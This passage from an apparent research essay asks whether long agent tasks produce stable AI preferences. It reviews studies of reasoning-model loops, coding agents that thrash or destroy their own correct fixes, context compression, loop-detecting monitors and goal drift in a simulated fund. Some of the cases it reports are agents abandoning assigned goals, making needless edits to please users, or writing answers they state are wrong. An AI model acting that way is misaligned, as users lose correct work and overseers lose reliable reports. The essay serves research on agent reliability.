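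These results come from short tasks. The main grid example allowed at most eight steps, and the language models made a single choice from a list. An agent that chooses randomly between designs at step 1 of a long coding task must keep to that choice at steps 10, 20 and 30, and neither experiment tested whether agents do this.

The proposal also relies on training to remove some kinds of waste. Thornley and colleagues describe an agent that chooses randomly between lengths and then spends resources to make one more likely. They compare it to a person who freely decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it, and they expect training to teach advanced agents not to do this. They agree with supporters of coherence that training can remove self-defeating behaviour, but they think an agent could lose that behaviour and still have gaps in its preferences.

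### A coherent run and a coherent model

Sceptics also argue that becoming capable and becoming coherent take different kinds of work, so any mind with limited resources has to trade them off. In their view, capability is mostly knowledge of the world, while coherence requires knowing and changing oneself. Someone who wants to achieve more might earn money, befriend powerful people or take courses, while someone who wants their aims to fit together might spend a long holiday thinking about what they have wanted over the years. These activities compete for time, and some people who pursue inner harmony accomplish little else.

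Coherence might be especially hard to achieve in neural networks. A language model learns from huge amounts of text and then from rewards, and it ends up with many habits triggered by different situations. It acquires these habits long before it can reflect on them. Further training could improve the habits that matter for a task without making them consistent with the rest.

The analogy with people has a weakness, because a model doesn't need time off to reflect. Training changes its weights from outside and could reconcile two conflicting habits without the model noticing either. People can also be very coherent for a while without much self-knowledge. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers may pursue a single aim for twenty minutes, however conflicted they are about the rest of their life. A long coding task might need only this temporary coherence.

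The objection that sceptics find most plausible is that any process that completes a task must be coherent. They can accept that a run must be coherent while denying that the model must be. In a coherent run, nearly all the steps serve the same ends. A coherent model would also rank the same options the same way across different prompts and histories, given the same relevant facts. An agent that completes A in half its runs and B in the other half may therefore have coherent runs without being a coherent model.

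When training rewards a run, it changes the model's weights to reinforce each output given the history before it. If one successful run begins with design A and another with design B, training reinforces continuing each design after a history that contains it. The model could learn to continue whichever design it has already begun, which would produce coherent runs without a stable ranking of designs.

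One could test this by making many copies of a run at step 40, when the agent is halfway through B, and removing every trace of its decision while keeping the instructions and everything it has learned about the two designs. If the model still chooses B in nearly every copy, the preference doesn't depend on the record. If it chooses A in half of them, the record was what kept the agent working on B.

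Some researchers see signs that models already have preferences of their own, because models trained as agents consistently seem keen to finish tasks. Sceptics reply that a model that valued completing tasks for its own sake might look for extra tasks or try to persuade users to provide them, and these models don't. They think the models just try to carry out the instructions they are given. That would still be a stable disposition, but the model's other priorities could still vary with the prompt.

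### Stability from plans, notes and tools

People often stick to a plan without changing what they want. Someone who knows they will want to browse Twitter at midnight can leave their phone outside the bedroom. They will still want to browse, but doing so will take more effort. An agent's files and tools can similarly help it stick to a plan without changing its preferences.

A written plan can record that the agent has chosen B and will reconsider only if B fails the memory test. At the second choice in the tree, the agent then only has to check whether B has failed the test, rather than compare B with A−. Notes can also record that a finished version of A once existed. The critics' rule depends on that fact, and context compression might remove it.

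Tests work differently, because they show what a change has broken. An agent that reruns its tests after every edit will quickly discover that it has deleted a necessary line, and can put it back before building on the mistake. But tests can't stop an agent from alternating between two designs that both pass.

Version control saves earlier states of the code so that a programmer can restore them, which reduces the work lost when an agent changes its mind. If the agent saved A before deleting it, it could go back to the documented version instead of writing A−. This can save many steps on long tasks. In the model where every reversal sends the agent back to zero, an agent that reverses on 5% of its steps needs nearly 3,400 steps to complete 100 subgoals. If it could restore its work so that a reversal wasted only one step, it would need about 105. But it would still change its mind just as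 often, and easier reversals might even encourage it to switch more.

All these supports help only if the model uses them. A model that rewrites its plan whenever it comes to prefer another design gains little from having one. Long tasks could therefore select for a stable habit of consulting the record and following it, even if the model's ranking of designs stayed unsettled. If the harness supplies a plan throughout training, a model whose preferences would shift without one may lose no reward, so training would do little to stabilize those preferences.

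## The view that loops are errors of learning and memory

An agent can repeat itself or undo its own work even when its goal and its ranking of options stay the same. It may never have learned to recognise the step that would make progress, or it may have lost the record of what it already tried. If most loops arise in these ways, long tasks mainly select for better learning and memory.

### Loops in mathematical reasoning

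Much of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine of these models problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They ran each model 20 times per problem at each of six temperatures. A language model gives every possible next word-piece a probability, and the temperature determines how the software picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable piece, and at 1 it samples according to the model's probabilities.

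A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 word-pieces at least 20 times. This rule is strict, but when the researchers loosened it to 10 word-pieces and 10 repeats, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model had used several times.

All nine models looped at temperature 0. One of them, OpenThinker3-1.5B, is a "student" trained on reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the researchers attribute the gap to errors in learning. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest and 13% to the 20 easiest. Its task was the same in both cases, so a change in its aims would be an odd explanation.

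The Phi-4 models, by exception, looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it. A small amount of additional reinforcement learning made little difference. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses, and the version with the extra training looped in 45%.

The researchers also examined single loops. In one problem, the models had to find the probability that G is in the last word of a sorted list of six two-letter words, made by pairing twelve letters and putting each pair in alphabetical order. The student kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had both models continue from there five times at temperature 0. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. At temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained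 an insight that helps solve the problem, compared with one of the student's.

### How an easy action wins

Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with their Proposition 3.1. Suppose the training examples contain n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right action. In each kind, the right action appears with probability 1 − p. An easy action that is the same in every situation, such as restating a fact or starting again, appears with probability p. If the model can't tell the situations apart, it must use one set of probabilities for all of them, with q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the n right actions.

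Training minimises the average of −log q for the actions that the examples take, which is

L = −p·log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)·(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ).

The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, no such exchange can reduce L, which requires the benefit of a small increase to be the same for every action:

p/q₀ = (1 − p)/(n·qᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

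Each probability is therefore proportional to its weight in L. The weights are p for the easy action and (1 − p)/n for each of the others, and they already add up to 1. So

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

The easy action keeps its full probability, while the probability of the right action is divided among n candidates. If the right action is taken in 70% of the examples and there are five candidates, each candidate gets 0.14 and the easy action gets 0.3. At temperature 0 the model takes the easy action every time, although the right action was more than twice as common in its examples. With two candidates, each would get 0.35 and the model could still take the right action, but with three or more it takes the easy one.

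If the easy action leads back to the same situation, the model faces the same choice with the same probabilities and makes it again. A coding agent could get stuck this way when a test fails and the fault might be in any of five functions. The right repair varies from case to case, but the agent can always reread the error message, and doing so always returns it to the same situation.

To test whether a real network behaves like this, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a puzzle. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, each four steps long, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The training examples were walks that, at each step, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Each puzzle lists all the connections, so it contains enough information to work out the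 right branch, but this is hard for transformers to learn. Every step after the junction is easy because there is only one way forward.

At temperature 0, the network often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, whereas choosing a branch at random would have reached it in 20%. Shortening the branches to two steps made the right branch easier to learn, and the looping almost disappeared. The number of branches and the chance of jumping back in the examples stayed the same.

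### Returning to the same mistake

Agents also return to options that have already failed. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks chose among the five branches with equal probability, followed one to its end, and started again if the goal wasn't there. This was easy to learn, since the correct probability at the junction was 0.2 for each branch. The network came close, but its small errors favoured some branches, and these tended to be the same ones each time it came back. At temperature 0, it visited its most-used branch nearly 12 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in 44% of puzzles.

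The branch the network ranked second was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits. The network never takes that branch at temperature 0, which suggests that it was not just copying its own earlier choice. Pipis and colleagues conclude that its errors are correlated over time. They prevented these loops by making the walks in the examples slightly less likely to re-enter a branch. The network then never revisited a branch at temperature 0 and solved every puzzle.

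Errors of both kinds can combine to make a known failure the most probable choice. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the right branch half the time and each of four wrong branches an eighth of the time. A network that can't identify the right branch can still recognise, from its history, a wrong one it has just tried, and the training walks return to such a branch with probability 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so at temperature 0 the network goes back to the branch that just failed. It visited its most-used branch about 17 times per puzzle because that was the only branch it could distinguish from the rest, though an observer might mistake this for a strong attachment.

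### Growing confidence and the limits of temperature

Repetition makes further repetition more likely. In the student's AIME loops, the probability of the most likely next word-piece rose towards 1 as the loop went on. The researchers reproduced this in the puzzle by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. With each return to the junction, the network became more likely to jump back to the start.

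Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that loops begin when a model reaches an impasse. The model starts many sentences with "But" or "Wait", and it repeats ideas before it repeats wording. They found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it had learned from a teacher. On their 700 problems designed to provoke loops, one student model with 8 billion parameters looped in 15% of responses, while another with 32 billion looped in 50%. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less, but only compared models within the same family. Limited capacity may therefore be only one of several reasons why a model fails to learn the right step.

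Raising the temperature reduces looping without correcting these errors. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example with five candidates at 0.14 each and an easy action at 0.3, the effect is as follows:

| Temperature | Chance of the easy action | Chance of the right action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
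| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

Raising the temperature breaks up the loop, but the right action stays unlikely. Even a very high temperature can only make all six actions equally likely, so the chance of the right one never exceeds one in six. A model that had learned to recognise the right action would take it 70% of the time at temperature 1.

The puzzles showed the same limit. When the training walks included some wrong branches, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In the version with equally likely branches, the errors were small and the network's walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

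Mathematics problems and puzzles differ from long agent tasks, but some evidence from agents is similar. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work through a command line. The agents' actions became more predictable tens or hundreds of turns before a loop began. Adjusting the temperature during the run lowered the loop rate from 13.7% to 8.2% for one model and from 26.7% to 22.9% for another, so most of the loops remained.

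### When the record is missing

Context compression can put even a well-trained model in the position that Proposition 3.1 describes. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can have the same summary. Suppose an agent has tested design B in one run and found that it exceeds the memory limit, but hasn't tested B in another run. If both summaries say only that A is finished and B is an alternative, the model has to treat the two cases alike, so it may start on B again in the run where B has already failed. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of an agent's latest action, the agent repeated that action in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

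Some of this repetition is sensible. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), the model Kimi K2.7 took about 37 steps per coding task with its full history, 11 of which reread files it had already opened. Compression methods that delete old tool results added about four or five rereadings per task, which made up almost all of the extra steps. An agent that can no longer see a file's contents learns something by opening it again, so these added rereadings aren't loops in the strict sense.

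Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a software fault, introduced into the company's coding agent in March 2026, that created something like a natural experiment. The agent was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The company traced these complaints to the fault and fixed it in April. The fault was in the software around the model, so the repetition didn't require any change in the model itself. But the evidence is rough because it rests on users' complaints, and a separate change had reduced the model's default reasoning effort for much of the same period.

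### Loops that come from the surroundings

An agent may also repeat itself because its surroundings keep presenting it with the same situation. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave language models a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. The agent picks one part at a time and has 20 moves to free a target part. With a real lockbox and a robot arm, OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of each part's position. All eight successes came within 11 moves with plain colour images and within 15 with the description, even though o1 misread the result of about 22% of its moves with the images and 5% with the description.

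To test whether the misreadings helped, the researchers ran GPT-4o on a simulated lockbox and sometimes told it the opposite of what its move had done. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23% of trials. When they reversed 40% of the reports, it solved about 2.85 times as many. The share of trials in which it repeated a sequence of three or more moves fell by about a quarter, from roughly 80%.

Their explanation is that a failed move leaves the box as it was, so the agent sees the same state again and nothing prompts it to try another move. A false report breaks the repetition without improving the agent's understanding of the puzzle or changing its goal, so a change in preferences probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, fewer loops are only correlated with more successes, and the simulation used an older model with 30 trials at each noise level.

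Instructions can have a similar effect. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose saved notes included an instruction to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". The agent turned pages 2.3 times as often with that instruction as without it.

In other cases the harness causes the loop. Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the harness prompts the model for a plan, discards any error when parsing the reply, and tries again until it gets a usable plan. There is no limit on attempts, so a model that always formatted its plans wrongly would keep writing them forever. Another harness prompts the model to "Respond with a real output" whenever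 the reply is empty, also with no limit on retries.

A cap on the turns one agent can take won't stop a loop if an outer process keeps restarting that agent. The study examined code rather than runs, so its count doesn't measure how often these loops occur in practice. The log of a run with such a loop could look like thrashing, with one discarded plan after another, even if the model never saw that its earlier plans had failed.

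### Whether a loop can reveal a preference

Supporters of the view that long tasks select for stable preferences can reply that economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, without asking what goes on in their heads. By that standard, a model that reliably takes the easy action prefers it, whatever caused the disposition. Supporters can add that the standard should be applied consistently. If reliably steering towards a goal counts as wanting it in the behaviourist sense, then an agent that reliably steers back to the start should count as wanting to return there.

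However, this method gives strange results when applied to the puzzle. At the start, the network chooses to go to the junction, and at the junction it chooses to go back to the start. If we read these choices as a ranking of the two places, its preference reverses at every step, although the probabilities it has learned may hardly change. We can explain the choices without any reversals by supposing that the network is heading for the goal but can't always identify the right branch. This also explains why the same kind of network hardly ever goes back and forth when the branches are short, which a liking for going back and forth would not.

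Some repeated choices also conflict with what the model writes. *Answer Thrashing* summarises a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had calculated that an answer was either 405 or 810 milliwatts, but it repeatedly wrote 81.0, and also wrote that it kept giving the wrong number. If we inferred its preferences from its choices, we would conclude that it preferred 81.0.

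Even if the reply is right, it gives little support to the view it is meant to defend. By this standard, a model that takes the easy action every time already has a stable preference. Training that stopped it from looping would replace that preference with another stable one, not make an unstable preference stable.

### Restoring the missing information

To help separate the two readings, researchers could copy a run just before the agent repeats an action and add what its history lacks, such as the record of an earlier attempt or its reason for rejecting design A. They would keep the instructions and files the same and sample the next action many times. If the agent stops repeating itself, it was probably missing information. If it continues, they could tell it which step would make progress. An agent that still goes back when both options are equally easy to carry out is more likely to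 have a preference.

False reports reduced looping in the lockbox results, so an agent might stop repeating itself simply because its prompt has changed. To control for this, some copies of the run should receive the same amount of irrelevant text. If only the relevant information stops the loop, the agent stopped because of what the information said.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. Their agent worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They chose 590 points where the harness had compressed the agent's history, restored the same app state at each, and let copies of the agent continue for up to five actions. Some copies had the recent interactions word for word, and others had a summary of them. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be blocked, and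 about 3 points more likely to repeat an earlier call. The gap in repeated calls grew at the next action.

The model, the task and the state of the apps were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the form of the history. The researchers couldn't fully determine whether the summaries had left out something important or the agent had failed to use what they contained. Some of the repeated calls may also have been useful, because they recovered information missing from the summaries.

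If an agent kept looping after all this help, that would still not show that it prefers going back. On another AIME problem, Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's text from different points. It found the student's mistake and reached the right answer every time from an earlier point, but got stuck in all five attempts at temperature 0 when it started deep inside a loop. The repeated text may have been enough to keep a model looping on a problem it could otherwise solve, so the experiment should also include copies with the repetitions removed.

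## How often agents undo their own work, and what it costs

Researchers can restore missing information to copies of a run to help find out why an agent reversed a step, but they need many samples to test even one step. Studies of ordinary runs cover far more cases and can measure how often agents undo their work and how those runs end, though they usually can't show why the agents undid it.

The Django run in which Qwen3-32B destroyed its own correct fix comes from a study by Kim and colleagues, who analysed 16,758 coding runs by seven models in three harnesses. Of these, 9,500 were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The other 7,258 were on PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

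### Comparing a run with a reference fix

Each task comes with a reference fix, a change to the code that is known to solve the issue. From it the researchers listed the files and functions that an agent would have to change, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. They then calculated what share of these the agent opened, read and edited. For edits, the share is

R = |H* ∩ H| / |H*|,

where H* is the set of functions that the reference fix changes and H is the set that the agent changed. An agent that edits one of two required functions scores 0.5.

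Kim and colleagues sorted the failed runs by the first stage at which the share fell below one half. Some agents never opened the right files, some opened them but missed the right functions, and some read the right functions but edited different ones. The rest edited at least half of the right functions and still failed the tests. In runs on SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-Agent harness, this last group made up 914 of the 1,607 analysable failures, and between 65% and 69% of failures for each of the five more capable models.

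An agent that fixes a bug correctly but in a different place will score badly on this comparison. This seems uncommon. On 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful models all changed exactly the same functions. But tasks that several models can solve are probably easier than average, and harder ones may allow more varied solutions.

### Thrashing and corrupted fixes

The researchers sorted the 914 failures with an automatic rule based on three numbers: the share of the reference fix's deleted lines that also appear in the agent's edits, the share of the fix's added text that the agent reproduced, and the number of times the agent edited the right file. If both shares exceeded one half, the rule labeled the run as a nearly correct fix that the agent later corrupted, a group of 97 runs (10.6%). Among runs that resembled the reference less closely, most of those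 with three or more edits to the right file counted as thrashing, which accounted for 266 runs (29.1%). Most of the other runs had faulty logic or changed the wrong function in the right file.

Thrashing and corruption together account for 363 of the 3,500 runs that the seven models made on this benchmark in this harness, or about a tenth. The rate varied between models, and the published percentages work out to 37 of GPT-5's 500 runs and 66 of Qwen3-32B's.

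These totals may overstate how often agents destroyed good work. The rule for corrupted fixes measures only how closely the agent's edits resembled the reference, so it doesn't show that a later edit did the damage. When Kim and colleagues compared the 97 runs with the reference block by block, 5 contained an exact match, 25 a near match, 66 a partial match and 1 no real match. So agents clearly had the fix, or nearly had it, in at most 30 runs, about 3% of the 914. The rule for thrashing is also loose. It counts edits without checking whether any of them survived, so it could include an agent that built one wrong solution in three stages and never reversed any of it.

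The rule also seems to miss some cases of thrashing and corruption. A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures by hand without seeing the rule's labels. Across three broad groups, the researcher's labels matched the rule's for 90 failures. The researcher labelled the other ten as thrashing or corruption, while the rule put them in a different group. With moderate changes to the rule's thresholds, the combined share of thrashing and corruption, originally 39.7%, ranged from 36% to 56%.

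The five exact matches are the most convincing cases. In each, the agent wrote the reference fix and then lost it in a later edit. When the researchers restored the fixes and ran the full test suites, all five passed, so freezing the code at the right moment would have turned these failures into successes.

Choosing that moment would be harder in practice. The researchers found it by comparing each edit with the reference fix and confirmed it with the benchmark's own tests, which agents normally can't see. A working agent would have to rely on tests it wrote or found in the project. Testing after every relevant edit could also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

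On PolyBench, thrashing and corruption accounted for 32.3% of 455 comparable failures, ranging from 26.4% in Python to 42.1% in JavaScript. The pattern is therefore not limited to one benchmark or language, but it could depend on the harness, because the researchers applied the rule only to SWE-Agent runs. Agents in SWE-Agent usually edit a file by quoting the exact text they want to replace, so an edit fails if an earlier one has changed that text. Agents with other editing tools might thrash less.

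### Two runs in detail

One run that the rule labelled as corrupted shows that the label is weak evidence about an agent's aims. GPT-5 had to make chart legends work inside subfigures in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The legend code accepted only objects of the class Figure. The reference fix imports a broader class, FigureBase, and changes the type check to match.

At turn 48, GPT-5 changed the import exactly as the reference fix does. At turn 70, it also changed the type check correctly, but the same edit attached the legend to "parent.figure" instead of "parent", and the tests then failed.

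Kim and colleagues write that the import change alone would have been enough. But the reference fix changes both the import and the type check, and changing only the import would have left the type check referring to a class that the code no longer imported. So the agent made half of the fix at turn 48 and added the other half at turn 70, along with a mistake. It never undid its first edit, and both edits had the same goal.

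The GPT-5 run that ended with a change to an unrelated file is closer to a real reversal. The task was to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. In its first edit, the agent replaced the rule for years with code for reading the month and day. In its second, it removed that code and rewrote the handling of years, but left out the logic for choosing the century. It eventually gave up on the file and changed code that handles database migrations. The first two edits were different attempts at the same repair. The last could be a change of aim, but the agent may have come to believe the bug was elsewhere.

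### What run length reveals

Kim and colleagues also checked whether these problems were more common in longer runs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank every case in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Thrashing had a correlation of 0.34 with run length, and its share of failures rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest quarter. Corrupted fixes had a correlation of 0.001, and their share stayed at about 10% or 11% throughout.

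Agents might thrash more in long runs because they lose track of their earlier work. But thrashing also makes runs longer, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the two effects. The rule for identifying thrashing also adds to the correlation. It requires at least three edits, and short runs have less room for them, so thrashing would look more common in long runs even if an agent's judgement were as steady at step 60 as at step 10.

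More surprisingly, the share of corrupted fixes stayed flat as runs got longer. It would have risen if agents had the same small chance of changing their minds at every step, as in the simple model of self-undoing, or if they gradually lost memory. The damaging edit came a median of six steps after the good one. The researchers suggest that overconfident refinement is the cause, which fits the Matplotlib run.

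However, these percentages are shares of failed runs, so they leave out any agent that wrote a good fix, left it alone and passed the tests. The chance that an agent spoils a good fix could still depend on run length, and checking this would require data from successful runs too.

### Reversals in other studies

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for wasteful patterns. The runs came from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in two harnesses. One pattern was edit reversion, in which an agent reverses an edit it had applied successfully. It was more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

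"Successfully" here means only that the edit went through, whether or not it was right. In the researchers' example, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file at step 14, saw tests fail at steps 15 and 16, and restored the original at step 17. The agent had learned that its edit caused problems, so the backtracking was justified. A count of reversions that includes such cases can't measure how often agents change their minds without a reason.

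Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested five newer models when they had little reason to change anything. The models were given 50 short programs that were already clean and 10 larger programs by students. A simulated user asked the agent ten times to improve the structure of the code, without naming a problem or a goal. Standard measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request.

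The researchers counted the methods and classes that an agent added and later removed. On the short programs, the averages per program were:

| Model | Elements added and later removed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 |

Deleting something and then restoring it was less common, happening 1.32 times per program with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 times with each Claude model. In a test on a single program, GPT-5.5 made more reversals of both kinds at higher reasoning effort.

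These reversals resemble changes of preference, because a repeated request for improvement doesn't indicate which version is better. They may also come from a stable aim to comply. Each request asks for a change, so an agent that always wants to satisfy the user may keep editing after it runs out of useful edits, sometimes by removing something it added earlier. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes stated that the code needed no more work and edited it in the same turn. The setting also differs from a long task, since the reversals occurred across ten requests from a user rather than while an agent worked towards one goal by itself.

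Evidence from everyday use covers loops rather than undone work. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) examined about 42,800 sessions with coding agents at Meta. A language model classifier found loops in 5.21% of them. Signs of a loop included three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file. In a comparison of two models, the rate was 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that Opus was more prone to loops, because developers may have given it harder work.

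### Errors and recovery in successful runs

Mistakes are also common in successful runs. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and most of the 610 successful runs included mistakes. Agents saw signs of an error in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The two groups differed in whether agents responded to those signs in time and how long they then took. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed recovery attempts lasted a median of 12.

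For the failed runs, the researchers marked the point after which no agent recovered and classified what the agent mainly did from then on. In 15% of failed runs, the agent kept repeating essentially the same approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of all steps wasted after that point. In another 24%, the agent kept trying to repair the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of the wasted steps, and the median one continued for 21 more steps.

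An agent that misdiagnoses a problem may write and discard several fixes, which could look like thrashing even though its goal hasn't changed. A more stable preference could even make things worse if it made the agent stick to a mistaken plan. The agents in this study, which used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, typically made the error that decided the run by step 7, out of a median of 27 steps. Many of them would have benefited most from changing course early.

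### Why hard tasks complicate the comparison

Failed runs often contain more undone work than successful ones. Difficult tasks can lead to both undoing and failure, so this pattern doesn't show that undoing causes failure.

Suppose agents attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. They undo work in 10 of the easy runs and 40 of the hard ones. They succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks, whether or not they undo anything:

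| Tasks | Successes among runs with undoing | Successes among runs without undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 50 (40%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

Overall, the runs with undoing succeed much less often, but only because most of them are on hard tasks. On easy and hard tasks alike, undoing makes no difference to the success rate.

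Real data show a similar pattern. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,500 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Its closest measure of self-undoing is tool oscillation, in which an agent, at least twice, reads a file, makes an edit that fails or that it later overwrites, and reads the file again. The paper also counts rereading, in which an agent opens the same file three times within ten actions without editing it, and long searches, in which it takes at least ten steps in a row without editing or testing anything. It grades tasks by how long a person would need: under 15 minutes for easy, up to an hour for medium, and longer for hard.

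| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 13.8% |
| Rereading | 34.0% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 43.0% | 51.6% |
| Long searches | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 49.5% | 67.6% |

For every pattern, the gap between easy and hard tasks is larger than the gap between successful and failed runs. Tool oscillation is about four times as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, but less than twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

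Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task. Depending on the pair of agents, the failed run's edits were noticeably less stable than the successful run's in 15% to 44% of comparisons, and its choice of files differed in 38% to 95%. Differences in file choice were more common in every pairing. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs also came from different models or harnesses.

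The link between oscillation and failure also reversed on a harder benchmark. The odds of oscillation in successful runs were 0.55 times the odds in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, but 1.34 times the odds in failed runs on the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Only about 64 of the 1,330 runs on those Python tasks contained oscillation, so the reversal could be due to chance. It would also be expected if trying again sometimes helps on hard tasks.

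Failure can also cause undoing. An agent that can't find a working fix has good reason to keep replacing its attempts, while one that succeeds early stops and has no further chance to undo anything. Comparing runs of the same task doesn't rule this out, because an unlucky first attempt can lead an agent to thrash.

### What happens when someone interrupts a loop

Interventions give better evidence about causes. Liu and colleagues added a monitor to SWE-Agent that checked for repeated cycles of actions, skipped stages of work and long periods without progress. When it detected a cycle, it removed the latest step from the history and prompted the agent to summarise what was failing and choose one decisive next step. They tested the monitor on 86 cases where the same agent had repeatedly run into trouble.

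Cycles almost disappeared, and the agents solved more tasks. The success rate rose from 11.8% to 35.3% with DeepSeek-R1, from 8.7% to 21.7% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 10.9% to 17.8% with Devstral, a small coding model. Across the three models, total successes rose from about 9 to 19. The runs also became shorter. Devstral's average fell from 99.5 steps to 39.6.

The scoring can explain some of the gain with the monitor. Without the monitor, a case counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in every repeated run, while with it a single success was enough. The monitor also instructed agents to test their fixes before submitting them, which could have raised the success rate without affecting loops. Task difficulty can't explain the gain, because the tasks were the same with and without the monitor.

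Nanda and colleagues ran a larger trial at Meta. For 15 days, they randomly split live use of the company's coding agents in half. In one half, a second model monitored each session and sent the agent a corrective reminder when it detected a loop, a departure from the user's instructions or repeated tool errors. These sessions used less text and had fewer failed tool calls, and engineers had to step in less often.

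Because assignment was random, both halves should have had a similar mix of easy and hard work, so the trial shows that correcting agents' mistakes saves effort in everyday use. The reminders also covered problems other than looping, so the trial doesn't show how much of the saving came from stopping loops. It also didn't measure work that agents undid.

Researchers could measure the effect of undoing directly: when an agent reverses one of its own edits, they could restore that edit in a random half of cases. If the restored runs passed more often, the reversals were harmful. If they passed less often, most of the reversals were probably corrections, and training an agent to avoid them would make it worse.

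## Whether agents' goals and preferences change during a task

An agent may reverse an edit even though its goal hasn't changed. To test whether goals change, some researchers have given agents an explicit goal and checked whether their later choices still served it. Others have had models compare many pairs of options and looked for sets of choices that don't fit any single ranking.

### Returning to an earlier goal

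Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step represented one quarter of trading, and the agent received a budget and a list of stocks. It could trade stocks and look up each company's carbon emissions. The researchers told it at the start either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Polluting companies grew much faster than clean ones, so no purchase served both goals.

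In the test closest to a long task, the agent's main goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to return to its main goal and sell its polluting stocks. Nobody told it when the fund reached the target, so it had to check. The researchers decided in advance how many steps the fund would take to reach the target, up to 64, and made sure that the agent had more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks by then. They scored the agent's next ten steps.

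They measured drift in two ways, both relative to a baseline run that had no earlier phase and no pressure to change goals. Drift through action is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If that share is 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Drift through inaction measures the agent's failure to sell stocks from the profit phase. If those stocks make up 50% of the final portfolio, compared with 5% in the baseline run, the score is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

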